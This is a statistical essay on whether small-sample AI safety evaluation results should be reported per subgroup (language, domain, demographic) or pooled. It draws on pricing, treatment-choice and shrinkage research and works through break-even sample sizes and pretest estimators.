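# Pooled or per-subgroup reporting of AI safety evaluations when samples are small

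## Safety results by subgroup, and why the samples get small

A safety evaluation of a large language model (LLM) measures how often the model gives harmful responses to a set of test prompts. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. They can report a single failure rate, such as harmful responses to 5% of all prompts, or a separate rate for each language, subject domain or group of people. Separate rates give more information, but each rests on fewer prompts, and a rate computed from a dozen prompts is mostly noise. Firms face a similar choice between setting one price for all customers and one for each market segment, and research has found that a single price can work better when data are scarce. Whether the same is true of safety results depends partly on statistics and partly on what people use the results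 for.

### How an evaluation produces a failure rate

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a joint testing exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The testers took prompts from three existing datasets, some meant to draw out a harmful answer and others benign, and sent them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third LLM and human annotators each judged whether the responses were acceptable, and the human verdict counted wherever the two disagreed. The headline figure is the share of responses that passed.

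The failure rate is the share of responses that the grader marks as unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on harmful single-message requests without added instructions, so the failure rate is 5.33%. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, the failure rate drops to 0.47%.

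A failure rate depends on the model, the prompts and the grader. Anthropic grades this test conservatively on purpose. Many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use but counted as failures because they also contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a lower rate from the same responses. The choice of prompts matters as much. For one of the two datasets in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), trained annotators wrote prompts to fit definitions of four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, rather than sampling them from real use. A 5% failure rate on prompts like these therefore does not mean that 5% of real conversations go wrong.

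### Language, domain and demographic group

A subgroup is a slice of an evaluation, and evaluators usually define it by language, by subject domain or by a demographic attribute.

Language is the simplest way to divide the results. Anthropic tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian; Vij and colleagues cover ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Domains are less settled, because there is no standard for how finely to divide possible harms. The second dataset in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* contains six models' answers to the same 600 prompts, labeled for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Vij and colleagues use five categories, Anthropic uses 16 policy areas, and *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) lists each model's unsafe rates in 34 domains.

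A domain breakdown can change how a reader responds to a result. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described another slight drop against Opus 5, again mainly on illegal substances. A reader who saw only the overall rates would know that the newer models do slightly worse on harmful requests, but not that most of the decline is in one topic that developers could target.

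Demographic breakdowns are harder to pin down, because "the failure rate for older people" could mean at least three things.

A subgroup could consist of the people using the model or the people mentioned in prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate evaluation for users under 18, because an answer that is fine for an adult may be unsafe for a child. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which uses questions about members of different social groups to test whether the model falls back on stereotypes. A failure on that test could affect people who have never used the model.

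"Subgroup" could also refer to the people who judge whether a response is safe. A response that one group of graders finds harmless may strike another as threatening or demeaning. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, want dataset documentation to state who annotated the data, what instructions and pay they received, and how far they agreed. Some datasets allow results to be broken down by grader. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) use one of these, PRISM, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. The users who talked to the models in PRISM also graded every response for satisfaction. Many evaluations have too few graders for such a breakdown. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, most languages had only a limited number of reviewers and little cross-checking, so groups of graders can hardly be compared.

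Suppose a teenager asks a model for jokes about pensioners, and a 70-year-old grader rates the answer. The response counts under under-18s if evaluators split results by asker, but under older people if they split by the group mentioned or by judge. Splitting by asker or by mention divides up the prompts, so evaluators can fill gaps by writing more of them. Splitting by judge divides up the ratings instead, and extra prompts can't make up for having only two graders over 65.

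### Disaggregated evaluation

This practice is usually called disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define it as an evaluation in which performance "is assessed and reported separately for different groups of people". Mitchell and colleagues had already used the term in their proposal for model cards, short documents that accompany a released model, and Barocas and colleagues cite them for it. The 2021 paper added a systematic account of the choices involved in such an evaluation. Later work tends to credit it with the term as well, as Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) do in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The definition has since widened, and Kawano and colleagues apply the term to task domains and product lines as well as to people.

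AI researchers adopted the practice of reporting results by subgroup from other fields. Mitchell and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 1998 began requiring clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender.

Barocas and colleagues give an example of how an aggregate can hide a subgroup's results. In it, an evaluation has 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is useless to group B. With 50 points from each group, the same system would score 50%. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the evaluators happened to include.

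Breaking results down by one attribute at a time can leave the same sort of gap. Barocas and colleagues cite Gender Shades, a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women as a whole or on darker-skinned people as a whole. The researchers had to cross skin tone with gender to see this. A slice defined by two or more attributes, such as Hindi prompts about self-harm, is called a cell. Both Barocas and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results for cells alongside those for single attributes, but crossing attributes leaves fewer examples in each cell.

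### How the cells shrink

Take Anthropic's grid of seven languages and 16 policy areas, and suppose that the evaluators have 1,400 prompts to spread evenly over it. (The 1,400 is a round number for illustration.)

| Breakdown | Number of slices | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,400 |
| Language | 7 | 200 |
| Policy area | 16 | 87 or 88 |
| Language and policy area | 112 | 12 or 13 |
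| Language, policy area, and adult or under 18 | 224 | 6 or 7 |

Each attribute used to split the results multiplies the number of subgroups, but the number of prompts stays the same. A test that looks large overall can have only a dozen prompts for measuring how the model handles Korean requests about weapons.

With 12 prompts, the observed failure rate can only change in steps of about 8.3 percentage points. Suppose the model's true failure rate is exactly 5% in all 112 cells, so there are no differences to find. Each cell of 12 prompts then has a 54% chance of showing no failures, and about 60 cells would show none. About 13 would show two or more failures, a rate of at least 16.7%, and a reader of the full table could easily mistake them for weak spots.

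Real data rarely divide evenly, so some subgroups are even smaller. In the records of 5,000 diabetes patients that Herlihy and colleagues use, 2,689 patients are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Safety benchmarks also divide unevenly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) breaks down attacks on seven models by type of harm. The attacker tries to elicit 14 harmful behaviours in the physical harm category, but only one in privacy and property.

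Evaluators can keep subgroup samples from shrinking by repeating the full test in every language. Vij and colleagues did this, as far as translations allowed. Their full set has 699 prompts: 251 for attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Where the translation is complete, every category has at least 100 prompts in each language. But this required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts for nine languages, and people to read the answers in each language. Dividing the categories further also makes the samples small again, since only 12 of the privacy prompts come from the subset on sensitive information.

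Money is the main limit on sample size. Kawano and colleagues quote $9,337 in usage fees to run one model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, and open-ended answers also need human graders. Evaluators therefore work with the data they have, and Herlihy and colleagues note that they usually drop the smallest groups from the analysis or merge them into a category called "other". Either way, the rarest combinations disappear from the results, including any in which the system does badly.

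### Two estimates and their errors

Evaluators who keep a small cell can estimate its failure rate in two simple ways. The direct estimate is the failure rate in the subgroup's own results. If 1 of 12 Hindi self-harm prompts produced an unsafe response, that estimate is 8.3%. The pooled estimate is the failure rate across all the results, applied to every subgroup. A reader who assumes that an overall rate of 5% holds for Hindi speakers is using a pooled estimate, whether or not the evaluators intended it.

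Both are guesses at the subgroup's true failure rate, meaning the rate that the model would show over all the prompts of that kind and not just the few in the test. Statisticians judge such guesses by imagining that someone repeats the evaluation many times with fresh prompts. The definitions that Herlihy and colleagues set out are the standard ones:

- Bias is the average of the estimates over all those repetitions, minus the truth.
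- Variance is the average squared distance between an estimate and the estimates' own average. Its square root is the standard error, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the rate itself.
- Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the bias squared plus the variance.

The direct estimate is unbiased, so all of its error comes from variance, which is p(1 − p)/n for a true failure rate p and n independent prompts. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many prompts. In Anthropic's extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, the bare Fable 5.1 model responded appropriately 60% of the time, give or take 14 points. About 47 independent conversations would give that margin at the usual 95% level. The figure for Mythos 5, an earlier model, was 54%, also give or take 14 points, and Anthropic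 sensibly called the two models comparable.

The pooled estimate has lower variance than the per-subgroup estimates because it uses every prompt in the test, but it is biased for any subgroup whose true rate differs from the average.

Suppose the true failure rate is 5% over the whole test of 1,400 prompts and 9% for Hindi self-harm prompts. The table compares the pooled estimate with a direct estimate from 12 prompts and with the direct estimate evaluators would get if they had 200 prompts for this cell. Errors are in percentage points, and mean squared errors are in squared percentage points.

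| | Direct, 12 prompts | Direct, 200 prompts | Pooled, 1,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over repetitions | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Standard error | 8.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean squared error | 68 | 4 | 16 |

With 12 prompts, the pooled estimate's mean squared error is about a quarter of the direct estimate's, even though almost all of the pooled data comes from other languages and topics. With 200 prompts, the direct estimate's error is about a quarter of the pooled estimate's. The break-even sample size is somewhere in between and depends on how far the subgroup's true rate is from the average.

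The direct estimate from 12 prompts is right on average, but it varies so much that in about a third of repetitions it would be 0%, even though this subgroup's failure rate is nearly twice the average. The pooled estimate would stay close to 5%. Its errors would be smaller, but they would nearly always make the model look safer for this subgroup than it is.

When does the pooled result estimate a subgroup's safety more accurately than the subgroup's own result? And is accuracy on average the right goal for a safety report?

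## The result from pricing: one price can beat segment prices when data are few

A seller with few sales records faces much the same choice as an evaluator with few prompts. Suppose 100 students would each pay up to $6 for a product and 100 other customers would each pay up to $10. The best single price is $6, which brings in $1,200. Charging students $6 and the others $10, which economists call third-degree price discrimination, brings in $1,600. A seller who knows what customers will pay can never lose by setting separate prices, since they could charge both groups the same price.

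Real sellers have to estimate what customers will pay, so separate prices can lose money. If most students would pay less than $9 but the only student in the records was willing to pay $9, a seller relying on those records will charge students $9, and most won't buy. Xie, Zhu and Shishkin (2023) worked out how quickly such losses shrink as the data grow in *Information-theoretic limitations of data-based price discrimination*.

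### Setting K prices from n records

In their model, the seller has records of n customers. Each record contains the most that the customer would pay and one characteristic, such as income, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The seller cuts the range of the characteristic into K segments of equal width and, in each one, picks the price that would have earned the most from the recorded customers. Xie and colleagues compare the resulting revenue with what a seller with perfect knowledge would earn by tailoring the price to every value of the characteristic. In the worst case that their assumptions allow, the expected shortfall is at most a constant times

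(K/n)^(2/3) + 1/K^2

The first term is the revenue lost because each segment has few records, about m = n/K. Revenue is nearly flat around the best price, so a price that is off by a small amount d loses only about d². To tell the two prices apart, the seller relies on customers whose limits fall between them, and the noise in that comparison is about √(d/m). This noise is larger than the d² difference unless d exceeds about m^(-1/3). The chosen price is therefore typically off by about m^(-1/3), which loses about m^(-2/3) = (K/n)^(2/3) in revenue.

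The second term is the cost of charging everyone in a segment the same price. Each segment is 1/K wide and the best price changes smoothly along the characteristic, so the segment's price is off by up to about 1/K for some customers. Squaring this error, as before, gives 1/K^2.

Adding segments raises the first term, (K/n)^(2/3), and lowers the second, 1/K^2. The best number of segments is roughly where the two are equal, which gives K = n^(1/4) and makes both terms n^(-1/2). The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 records, with all constants set to 1 for illustration.

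| Segments (K) | Few records per segment | One price per segment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.047 |

Five segments are about as bad as 100. The exact minimum here is about 15 segments rather than 10, but that depends on the made-up constants. Whatever the constants, a seller needs 16 times as much data to justify twice as many segments.

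A seller who sets a single price uses all n records for one estimate, so the shortfall is about n^(-2/3). This shortfall has no second term because Xie and colleagues compare the seller with the best possible single price, not with perfectly tailored prices. They proved that no pricing method can beat either rate in the worst case, so a better way of drawing the segments can only improve the constant. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data with segment prices and about 2.8 times as much with a single price.

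The two rates measure shortfalls from different targets. Let G be the revenue gap between perfectly tailored prices and the best single price. Measured against perfectly tailored prices, the single-price seller falls short by roughly G + c·n^(-2/3) and the segmented seller by roughly C·n^(-1/2), for some constants c and C. The single-price seller's shortfall can never be less than G, so segment prices eventually earn more if the groups differ at all. With few records, a single price could earn more if G is small. But the constants are unknown, so the bounds don't give the sample size at which segment prices overtake a single price, or prove that a single price ever earns more. Xie and colleagues used data to examine whether it does.

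### The eBay auctions and the simulation

Xie and colleagues took their real data from 194 eBay auctions of the Palm Pilot M515, a handheld organizer. The winner of an eBay auction pays roughly the second-highest bid, so people have little reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. This makes a bid a fair estimate of what a person would pay. The 3,832 bids came from 1,203 bidders, and Xie and colleagues kept each person's highest bid. The characteristic was the bidder's eBay rating, which counts how often sellers had left feedback on them. The simulation used artificial customers whose willingness to pay rose with the characteristic according to a simple formula.

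For both, they drew samples of many sizes, set prices with one to five segments, and calculated the expected revenue. With the smallest samples, a single price earned the most, and each added segment lowered revenue. As the samples grew, pricing with more segments improved faster and eventually earned more than pricing with fewer.

This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the simulation's setup favored the single price. In its formula, the best price rises only from 0.50 for customers at one end of the characteristic's range to 0.58 for those at the other. Perfectly tailored prices would earn about 0.2% more than the best single price, and a gain that small is worth pursuing only with a lot of data.

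The two datasets also show how much the unknown constants matter. For a second comparison, Xie and colleagues let the number of segments grow with n^(1/4) and chose a different formula with that rate for each dataset. The eBay formula moves from one segment to two at about 410 records, and the simulation formula at 10,000. An evaluator with 1,400 prompts in two languages would therefore separate the languages under the eBay formula but pool them under the simulation formula.

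Some of the theory is specific to pricing. The power of 2/3 comes from the difficulty of finding the top of a nearly flat curve. A failure rate is an average, so the squared error of its estimate shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The n^(1/4) rule also needs an ordered characteristic, such as age, so that customers with similar values will pay similar amounts. Languages have no such order. When the characteristic has only a few separate values, as Xie and colleagues note, the single-price analysis applies to each value on its own. The error from merging two languages then depends on how much they differ, and no smoothness assumption limits it.

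The theory also assumes that no value of the characteristic is rare. Safety evaluations often violate this assumption, and pooling is most tempting for the smallest subgroups. Defining subgroups by several characteristics at once makes matters worse. Xie and colleagues conjecture that with d characteristics the shortfall can shrink no faster than n^(-2/(3+d)). If they are right, halving the shortfall with two characteristics would take almost six times as much data.

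### When to treat groups differently

Researchers who study treatment choice have debated a similar question for longer. A planner with results from a randomized trial of two treatments can give everyone the treatment that did better overall, or give each group the one that did better in that group. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) asked how large the trial must be before the planner can be sure that using more information about patients is the better policy.

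Manski judged policies by their regret, which is the average welfare lost compared with what a planner who knew the truth would achieve. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, a rule that picks the worse one in 30% of trials has a regret of 3 percentage points. Real planners don't know the true cure rates, so he calculated each rule's maximum regret, which is its regret under the possible cure rates that are worst for that rule. The minimax regret criterion is to choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

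*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, splits Manski's bound into the loss from treating different people alike and the loss from learning from a finite sample. These match the two terms in the pricing bound. The planner can be certain that separate rules are better once their finite-sample loss is smaller than the loss that merging could cause even with unlimited data.

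Very small samples can satisfy this condition. With two equally large groups, the formula in Opocher requires one patient per treatment in each group, or four people in total. Merging does so badly because maximum regret covers extreme cases, including one in which the new treatment is as good as possible for one group and as harmful as possible for the other. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the formula requires 19 patients per treatment in each group, and if it makes up 1%, about 1,840. Regret weights each group by its size, so a mistake about a small group adds little to the total.

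Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found the exact minimax regret rules instead of bounds, which removed the need for a minimum sample size. If nothing limits how far groups may differ, the planner should never pool, however few data there are, because results from one group then provide no guaranteed information about another. For example, a treatment that worked for 10,000 younger patients could have any effect on older ones.

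Suppose the planner knows each patient's blood pressure so precisely that no two patients have the same value. No patient in the trial then counts as evidence about the next person who needs treatment, so the minimax regret rule is to ignore the trial and choose the treatment by tossing a coin.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, called this result "pathological" and changed the assumption behind it. The planner can now assume a limit on how much a characteristic affects the outcome. If the limit is small enough, the minimax regret rule ignores the characteristic completely, even though its effect is not zero.

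The 2009 result sets no limit on how much groups can differ, so in the worst case pooling always loses. The 2012 result assumes a limit, and when that limit is tight, the extra data from pooling help more than the group differences hurt. The pricing result is like the 2012 one because it relies on smoothness assumptions, which limit how far apart the best prices for similar customers can be. The eBay and simulation results also come from two particular populations rather than the worst possible one, so a single price can earn more from actual eBay bidders and still have the larger maximum regret.

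*Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kurisu, 2022) compares the limit on group differences with the noise in the estimates. The limit, κ, is the furthest that any group's treatment effect can be from the average over groups. The noise, σ, is the standard error of each group's estimated effect. Separate rules are best when κ is large enough and a pooled rule is best when it is small enough, but the best rule in between is unknown. For that range, the paper proposes shrinkage, or partial pooling, which uses a value between the group's own estimate and the average. With many groups and equal standard errors, it proves that shrinkage has a lower maximum regret than either separate or pooled rules when κ is between 0.34σ and 0.75σ. If each group's standard error is 8 percentage points, that range is roughly 3 to 6 points.

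A larger trial reduces σ but not κ, so the case for separate rules gets stronger as data accumulate. The planner still has to choose κ, and Ishihara and Kurisu point out that earlier work on related problems found that there is no automatic way to choose such a limit from the data. Anyone who pools on these grounds therefore relies on a judgment about how different the groups could be.

### Pooling across products and stores

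Companies often face thousands of small estimation problems at once. For example, the fashion company Shein launches about 6,000 items a day and has little sales history for any of them. *Mostly Beneficial Clustering* (Li, Peng and Rong, 2023) describes three approaches: estimate demand for each item separately, use one estimate for all items, or group similar items into clusters and use one estimate per cluster.

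They also discuss a result by Gupta and Kallus, who studied decisions that combine each problem's own data with data from all the others. With enough problems, this can work better than deciding each one separately, even when the problems are unrelated. For example, data on umbrella sales could improve a company's estimates for phone chargers.

Pooling can help because the goal is to minimize the average cost over all the problems, and moving many noisy estimates a little toward a common value lowers their total error. Some individual estimates get worse, but this is acceptable to a company that cares about total profit. Li and colleagues add that pooling everything may have limited benefit when the problems differ considerably. Clustering can then help, although finding the clusters uses some of the data. When the clusters are close together, simple pooling does at least as well.

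Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, used sales data from several hundred stores of a European clothing retailer and found that demand estimates worked best when they combined a store's own data with data from all stores, rather than using either alone. The mixture gave more weight to a store's own data when it had more of them. Their theory assumes that customers' tastes in every store lie within some distance of a common center, which is the same kind of limit that Stoye introduced in 2012.

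Each method ranked the products by expected revenue, and Bekci and colleagues measured how much of the actual revenue in later, unused data came from the top-ranked ones. On average, the mixture captured 2.6 percentage points more than the separate estimates and 3.1 points more than the pooled one, and it beat each of them in more than 80% of the comparisons. The separate estimates therefore did about half a point better than full pooling, even in a business chosen for the study where data from a single store are often scarce, so scarce data alone don't guarantee that a single estimate for everyone will do better than separate ones.

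### What would have to be true of a safety report

The pricing result carries over to safety reports only under certain conditions.

For pooling to help, the subgroups have to differ little compared with the noise in their own results. At a true failure rate of 5%, a cell with 12 prompts has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so pooling might be safe if failure rates differed by only a point or two between languages. With only 12 prompts per cell, evaluators can't tell whether the differences are that small, so they would need other evidence, such as larger tests of similar models. Without it, they are in the situation Stoye analyzed in 2009, so results in English guarantee nothing about results in Kiswahili.

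Averaging errors over subgroups is also a choice, and all of the work above does it in some form. The seller adds up revenue from all customers, the planner weights each group by its size, and the company averages its costs over products. If a single price is far too high for a small group of customers, the seller can make up the loss elsewhere. In a safety report, the same averaging would let slightly better estimates for nine languages offset a badly wrong estimate for the tenth, even though speakers of the tenth language don't benefit from the better estimates.

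Finally, one action has to serve everyone. A seller can set a single price without knowing how the segments differ. A developer who must release a model everywhere or nowhere is in a similar position, and may need only the overall failure rate if the prompts reflect how people will use the model. But other readers have different decisions to make. A safety team wants to know which languages need more training data, and a hospital in Nairobi wants to know whether the model is safe for patients who write in Kiswahili. If the report gives only an overall rate, the hospital has to assume that the rate applies to its patients.

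## When the pooled rate is the more accurate number for a subgroup

In the earlier example of Hindi self-harm prompts, the pooled estimate was more accurate than the direct estimate when there were 12 prompts and less accurate when there were 200. A short calculation gives the sample size at which the two are equally accurate.

### The break-even sample size

Take one subgroup with a true failure rate of p and a sample of n prompts. The direct estimate's mean squared error is its sampling variance:

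p(1 − p)/n

The pooled estimate is biased by the gap, which is the difference between the subgroup's true rate and the overall rate. Its mean squared error is

gap² + variance of the pooled estimate

The second term is small. Leaving it out and setting the two errors equal gives the break-even sample size:

n = p(1 − p)/gap²

The pooled estimate has a lower mean squared error than the direct estimate only below a certain number of prompts. For the Hindi prompts, with a true rate of 9% against 5% overall, the two errors are equal at 0.09 × 0.91/0.04², or about 51 prompts.

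The table applies the formula to subgroups in a test with a pooled rate of 3%.

| True rate in the subgroup | Gap (percentage points) | Break-even sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2 | 25 |
| 2% | −1 | 196 |
| 4% | +1 | 384 |
| 5% | +2 | 119 |
| 13% | +10 | 11 |

Because the formula squares the gap between a subgroup's rate and the pooled rate, a subgroup with a small gap needs many prompts before its own result is the better guess. A subgroup that fails 4% of the time needs about 384, but even the largest category in the joint testing exercise by Vij and colleagues had only 251 per language. For a subgroup that fails 13% of the time, a dozen prompts are enough, though both estimates are then typically off by about 10 points.

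The 1% and 5% subgroups are equally far from the pooled rate, but the subgroup's own measured rate becomes as accurate as the pooled rate at 25 prompts for the 1% subgroup and at 119 for the 5% subgroup. Results vary less when failures are rarer, so a small sample gives a better estimate of a low rate. For a gap of a given size, the pooled rate therefore stays more accurate up to a larger sample size in subgroups where the model does worse than average, which are also the subgroups where it makes the model look safer than it is.

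Including the pooled estimate's variance changes the break-even sample size little unless the gap between the subgroup's rate and the pooled rate is small. In a test of 1,400 prompts with a 3% failure rate, the pooled estimate has a standard error of about 0.46 points. Including this variance lowers the break-even sample size from 384 to about 318 for the subgroup with a 4% failure rate and from 119 to 113 for the subgroup with a 5% rate. It stays at 11 for the subgroup with a 13% rate.

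The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. But evaluators often write several variants of one template, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey research. With m prompts per template, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different templates) to 1 (identical). With five variants per template and a ρ of 0.25, the factor is 2, so the 5% subgroup breaks even at about 238 prompts instead of 119.

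Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, compared direct estimates of a model's accuracy on each topic with predictions from a regression that used results on all topics. They drew small samples from large question-answering benchmarks 1,000 times, estimated the accuracy of four small language models from each sample, and used accuracy on the full benchmarks as the true value. The regression's predictions differed between models but hardly between topics, so they behaved much like a pooled estimate for each model.

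The regression tended to have lower error than the direct estimate for topics with 15 or fewer questions in the sample, while the direct estimate was generally more accurate for larger topics. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics have many questions, the regression's mean squared error was almost 20 times that of the direct estimate.

The figure of 15 shouldn't become a rule for safety tests, because Fogliato and colleagues used it to divide up their results and didn't estimate a break-even point. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the formula gives a break-even point of 15 questions only if the model's accuracy on the topic is about 13 points from its average. When failure rates are a few percent, the gaps between them are usually much smaller, so the break-even sample size is larger.

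### Adding up the errors over all groups

Evaluators can't apply the break-even formula directly, because it requires the subgroup's true rate, which is what they are trying to estimate. They can do somewhat better by asking whether pooling lowers the total error over all groups. That depends on how much the groups differ overall, which evaluators can estimate more reliably than any one group's gap.

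Suppose there are G groups with n prompts each. Let V be the sampling variance of one group's direct estimate, averaged over the groups. Let S² be the between-group variance, the sum of the squared gaps divided by G − 1.

If evaluators use direct estimates, the total error is G × V. If they pool, the squared gaps add up to (G − 1) × S². The pooled estimate also has a variance of its own, V/G, which counts once for each of the G groups and so adds V. Pooling therefore has the lower total error when

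(G − 1)S² + V < GV

Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by G − 1 leaves

S² < V

Pooling gives a lower total error across groups exactly when the between-group variance is smaller than the sampling variance of one group's estimate, regardless of the number of groups.

The next table uses the earlier 1,400-prompt test, now with an overall failure rate of 3%. The last column is the square root of V, calculated from the overall rate. If the standard deviation of the true subgroup rates is below this figure, pooling has the lower total error.

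| Breakdown | Prompts in each group | Largest spread at which pooling wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 languages | 200 | 1.2 points |
| 16 policy areas | 87 or 88 | 1.8 points |
| 112 cells | 12 or 13 | 4.8 points |

To use this condition, evaluators need an estimate of S². They can get one by subtracting V from the variance of the observed rates. That variance equals S² + V on average, because noise spreads the observed rates out even if the true rates are identical.

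For example, suppose the seven languages have 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 10 failures in 200 prompts each. Their failure rates range from 1.5% to 5%, but noise alone could explain this spread. The variance of the seven rates is about 1.42 squared percentage points, and noise alone would produce about 1.46. Subtracting the noise leaves no variance to attribute to real differences between the languages, so the best guess is that pooling has the lower total error.

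But this is weak evidence, because seven groups are too few to estimate a variance well. Even if the true between-group variance were at break-even, about one test in six would produce a spread this small.

Pooling can also reduce the total error across groups while increasing it for one of them. Suppose six languages have a true failure rate of 2.5% and a seventh has 6%, with 100 prompts in each. Compared with estimating each language separately, pooling cuts the total squared error by about a third, but it raises the seventh language's mean squared error from 5.6 to 9.4 squared percentage points.

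### Why a significance test pools too much

A common way to decide is to test whether the subgroup's rate differs significantly from the overall rate, and to use the pooled rate if it doesn't. Statisticians call the result a pretest estimate. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) analyzes a general version, in which a researcher has one unbiased but noisy estimate and one precise but possibly biased estimate. If a test finds no significant difference between them, the researcher combines the two, giving more weight to the precise one. If the difference is significant, the researcher uses only the unbiased one.

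This procedure sets the threshold for using the subgroup's own result too high. At break-even, the gap equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is one standard error of the direct estimate. The usual test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is 1.5 standard errors, the subgroup's own result is the more accurate number, but the evaluator will discard it most of the time.

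The required sample size grows with the square of this threshold, so the test needs about 3.8 times as many prompts as break-even to detect a gap half the time. The subgroup with a 5% failure rate reaches break-even at 119 prompts, where the test would detect its gap only about 17% of the time. Detecting it half the time would take about 456 prompts.

The table compares the mean squared errors of four policies, expressed as multiples of the direct estimate's sampling variance. The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the pooled rate has negligible variance.

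| True gap, in standard errors | Always direct | Always pooled | Pooled unless significant at 5% | Pooled unless the observed gap exceeds 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.44 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.95 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

The 5% test works well when there is no gap, and it does little harm when the gap is so large that the test nearly always finds it. It does worst in between. When the gap is two standard errors, the evaluator pools about half the time, and the average error is 2.4 times what it would be from always reporting the subgroup's own result. Lin and colleagues also say that pretest estimates are weakest when the bias is moderate. They add that the significance level here only sets the balance between bias and variance and no longer limits false alarms, and that the best setting depends on the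 unknown bias.

The last column uses 1.41 rather than 1 because the evaluator sees the observed gap, not the true one. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) point out in *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter* that the squared difference between two estimates includes noise and so tends to overstate the squared bias. When the pooled rate is very precise, the overstatement averages one sampling variance. A true gap of one standard error therefore produces, on average, an observed squared gap of two sampling variances, and the square root of that is 1.41 standard errors.

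Econometricians reached a similar cutoff by a different method. *The optimal size of a preliminary test of linear restrictions* describes it as well known that the best critical value for such a test under a minimax regret criterion is about two, whatever the degrees of freedom. For a single gap, this value applies to the squared gap divided by its variance, so the cutoff is again about 1.41 standard errors, which corresponds to a significance level of about 16%. The article also shows that this result no longer holds if the regression omits relevant variables, which it says is likely in practice.

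With many groups, a significance test can fail in the opposite direction. Evaluators could use a single test to check whether all the groups have the same rate, by comparing the observed variance between groups with V. At break-even, the ratio of observed variance to V averages 2 for any number of groups. For seven languages, the 5% test has a cutoff of about 2.1, which is close to that average. But with enough cells, the test can detect differences much smaller than the noise in each cell. For 112 cells the cutoff is about 1.2, so the test would often lead evaluators to report separate rates when the pooled rate has the lower total error.

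Choosing a better cutoff helps, but any cutoff still makes the evaluator switch abruptly between two numbers. Wallace and Toyoda (1976), in *Optimal Critical Values for Pre-Testing in Regression*, calculated the best cutoffs under one criterion but declined to recommend them, because shrinkage estimates do better than any pretest estimate by the same criterion. That result is about total error over several quantities.

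For a single quantity, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose a weighted average of the pooled rate and the direct estimate. If the pooled rate is very precise, its weight is V/(observed gap² + V), where V is now the sampling variance of the one direct estimate. The two estimates get equal weight when the observed gap is one standard error, and the pooled rate's weight falls to 20% at two standard errors. This average isn't always more accurate than the direct estimate. But they proved that, in large samples, its largest possible gain in accuracy over the direct estimate exceeds its largest possible loss, and that it has a smaller maximum regret than the pretest rules they considered.

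### Intervals for small cells

A subgroup's rate also needs an interval to show how far off it could be. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The share that a method actually captures is its coverage. The textbook method for a rate is the normal approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n)

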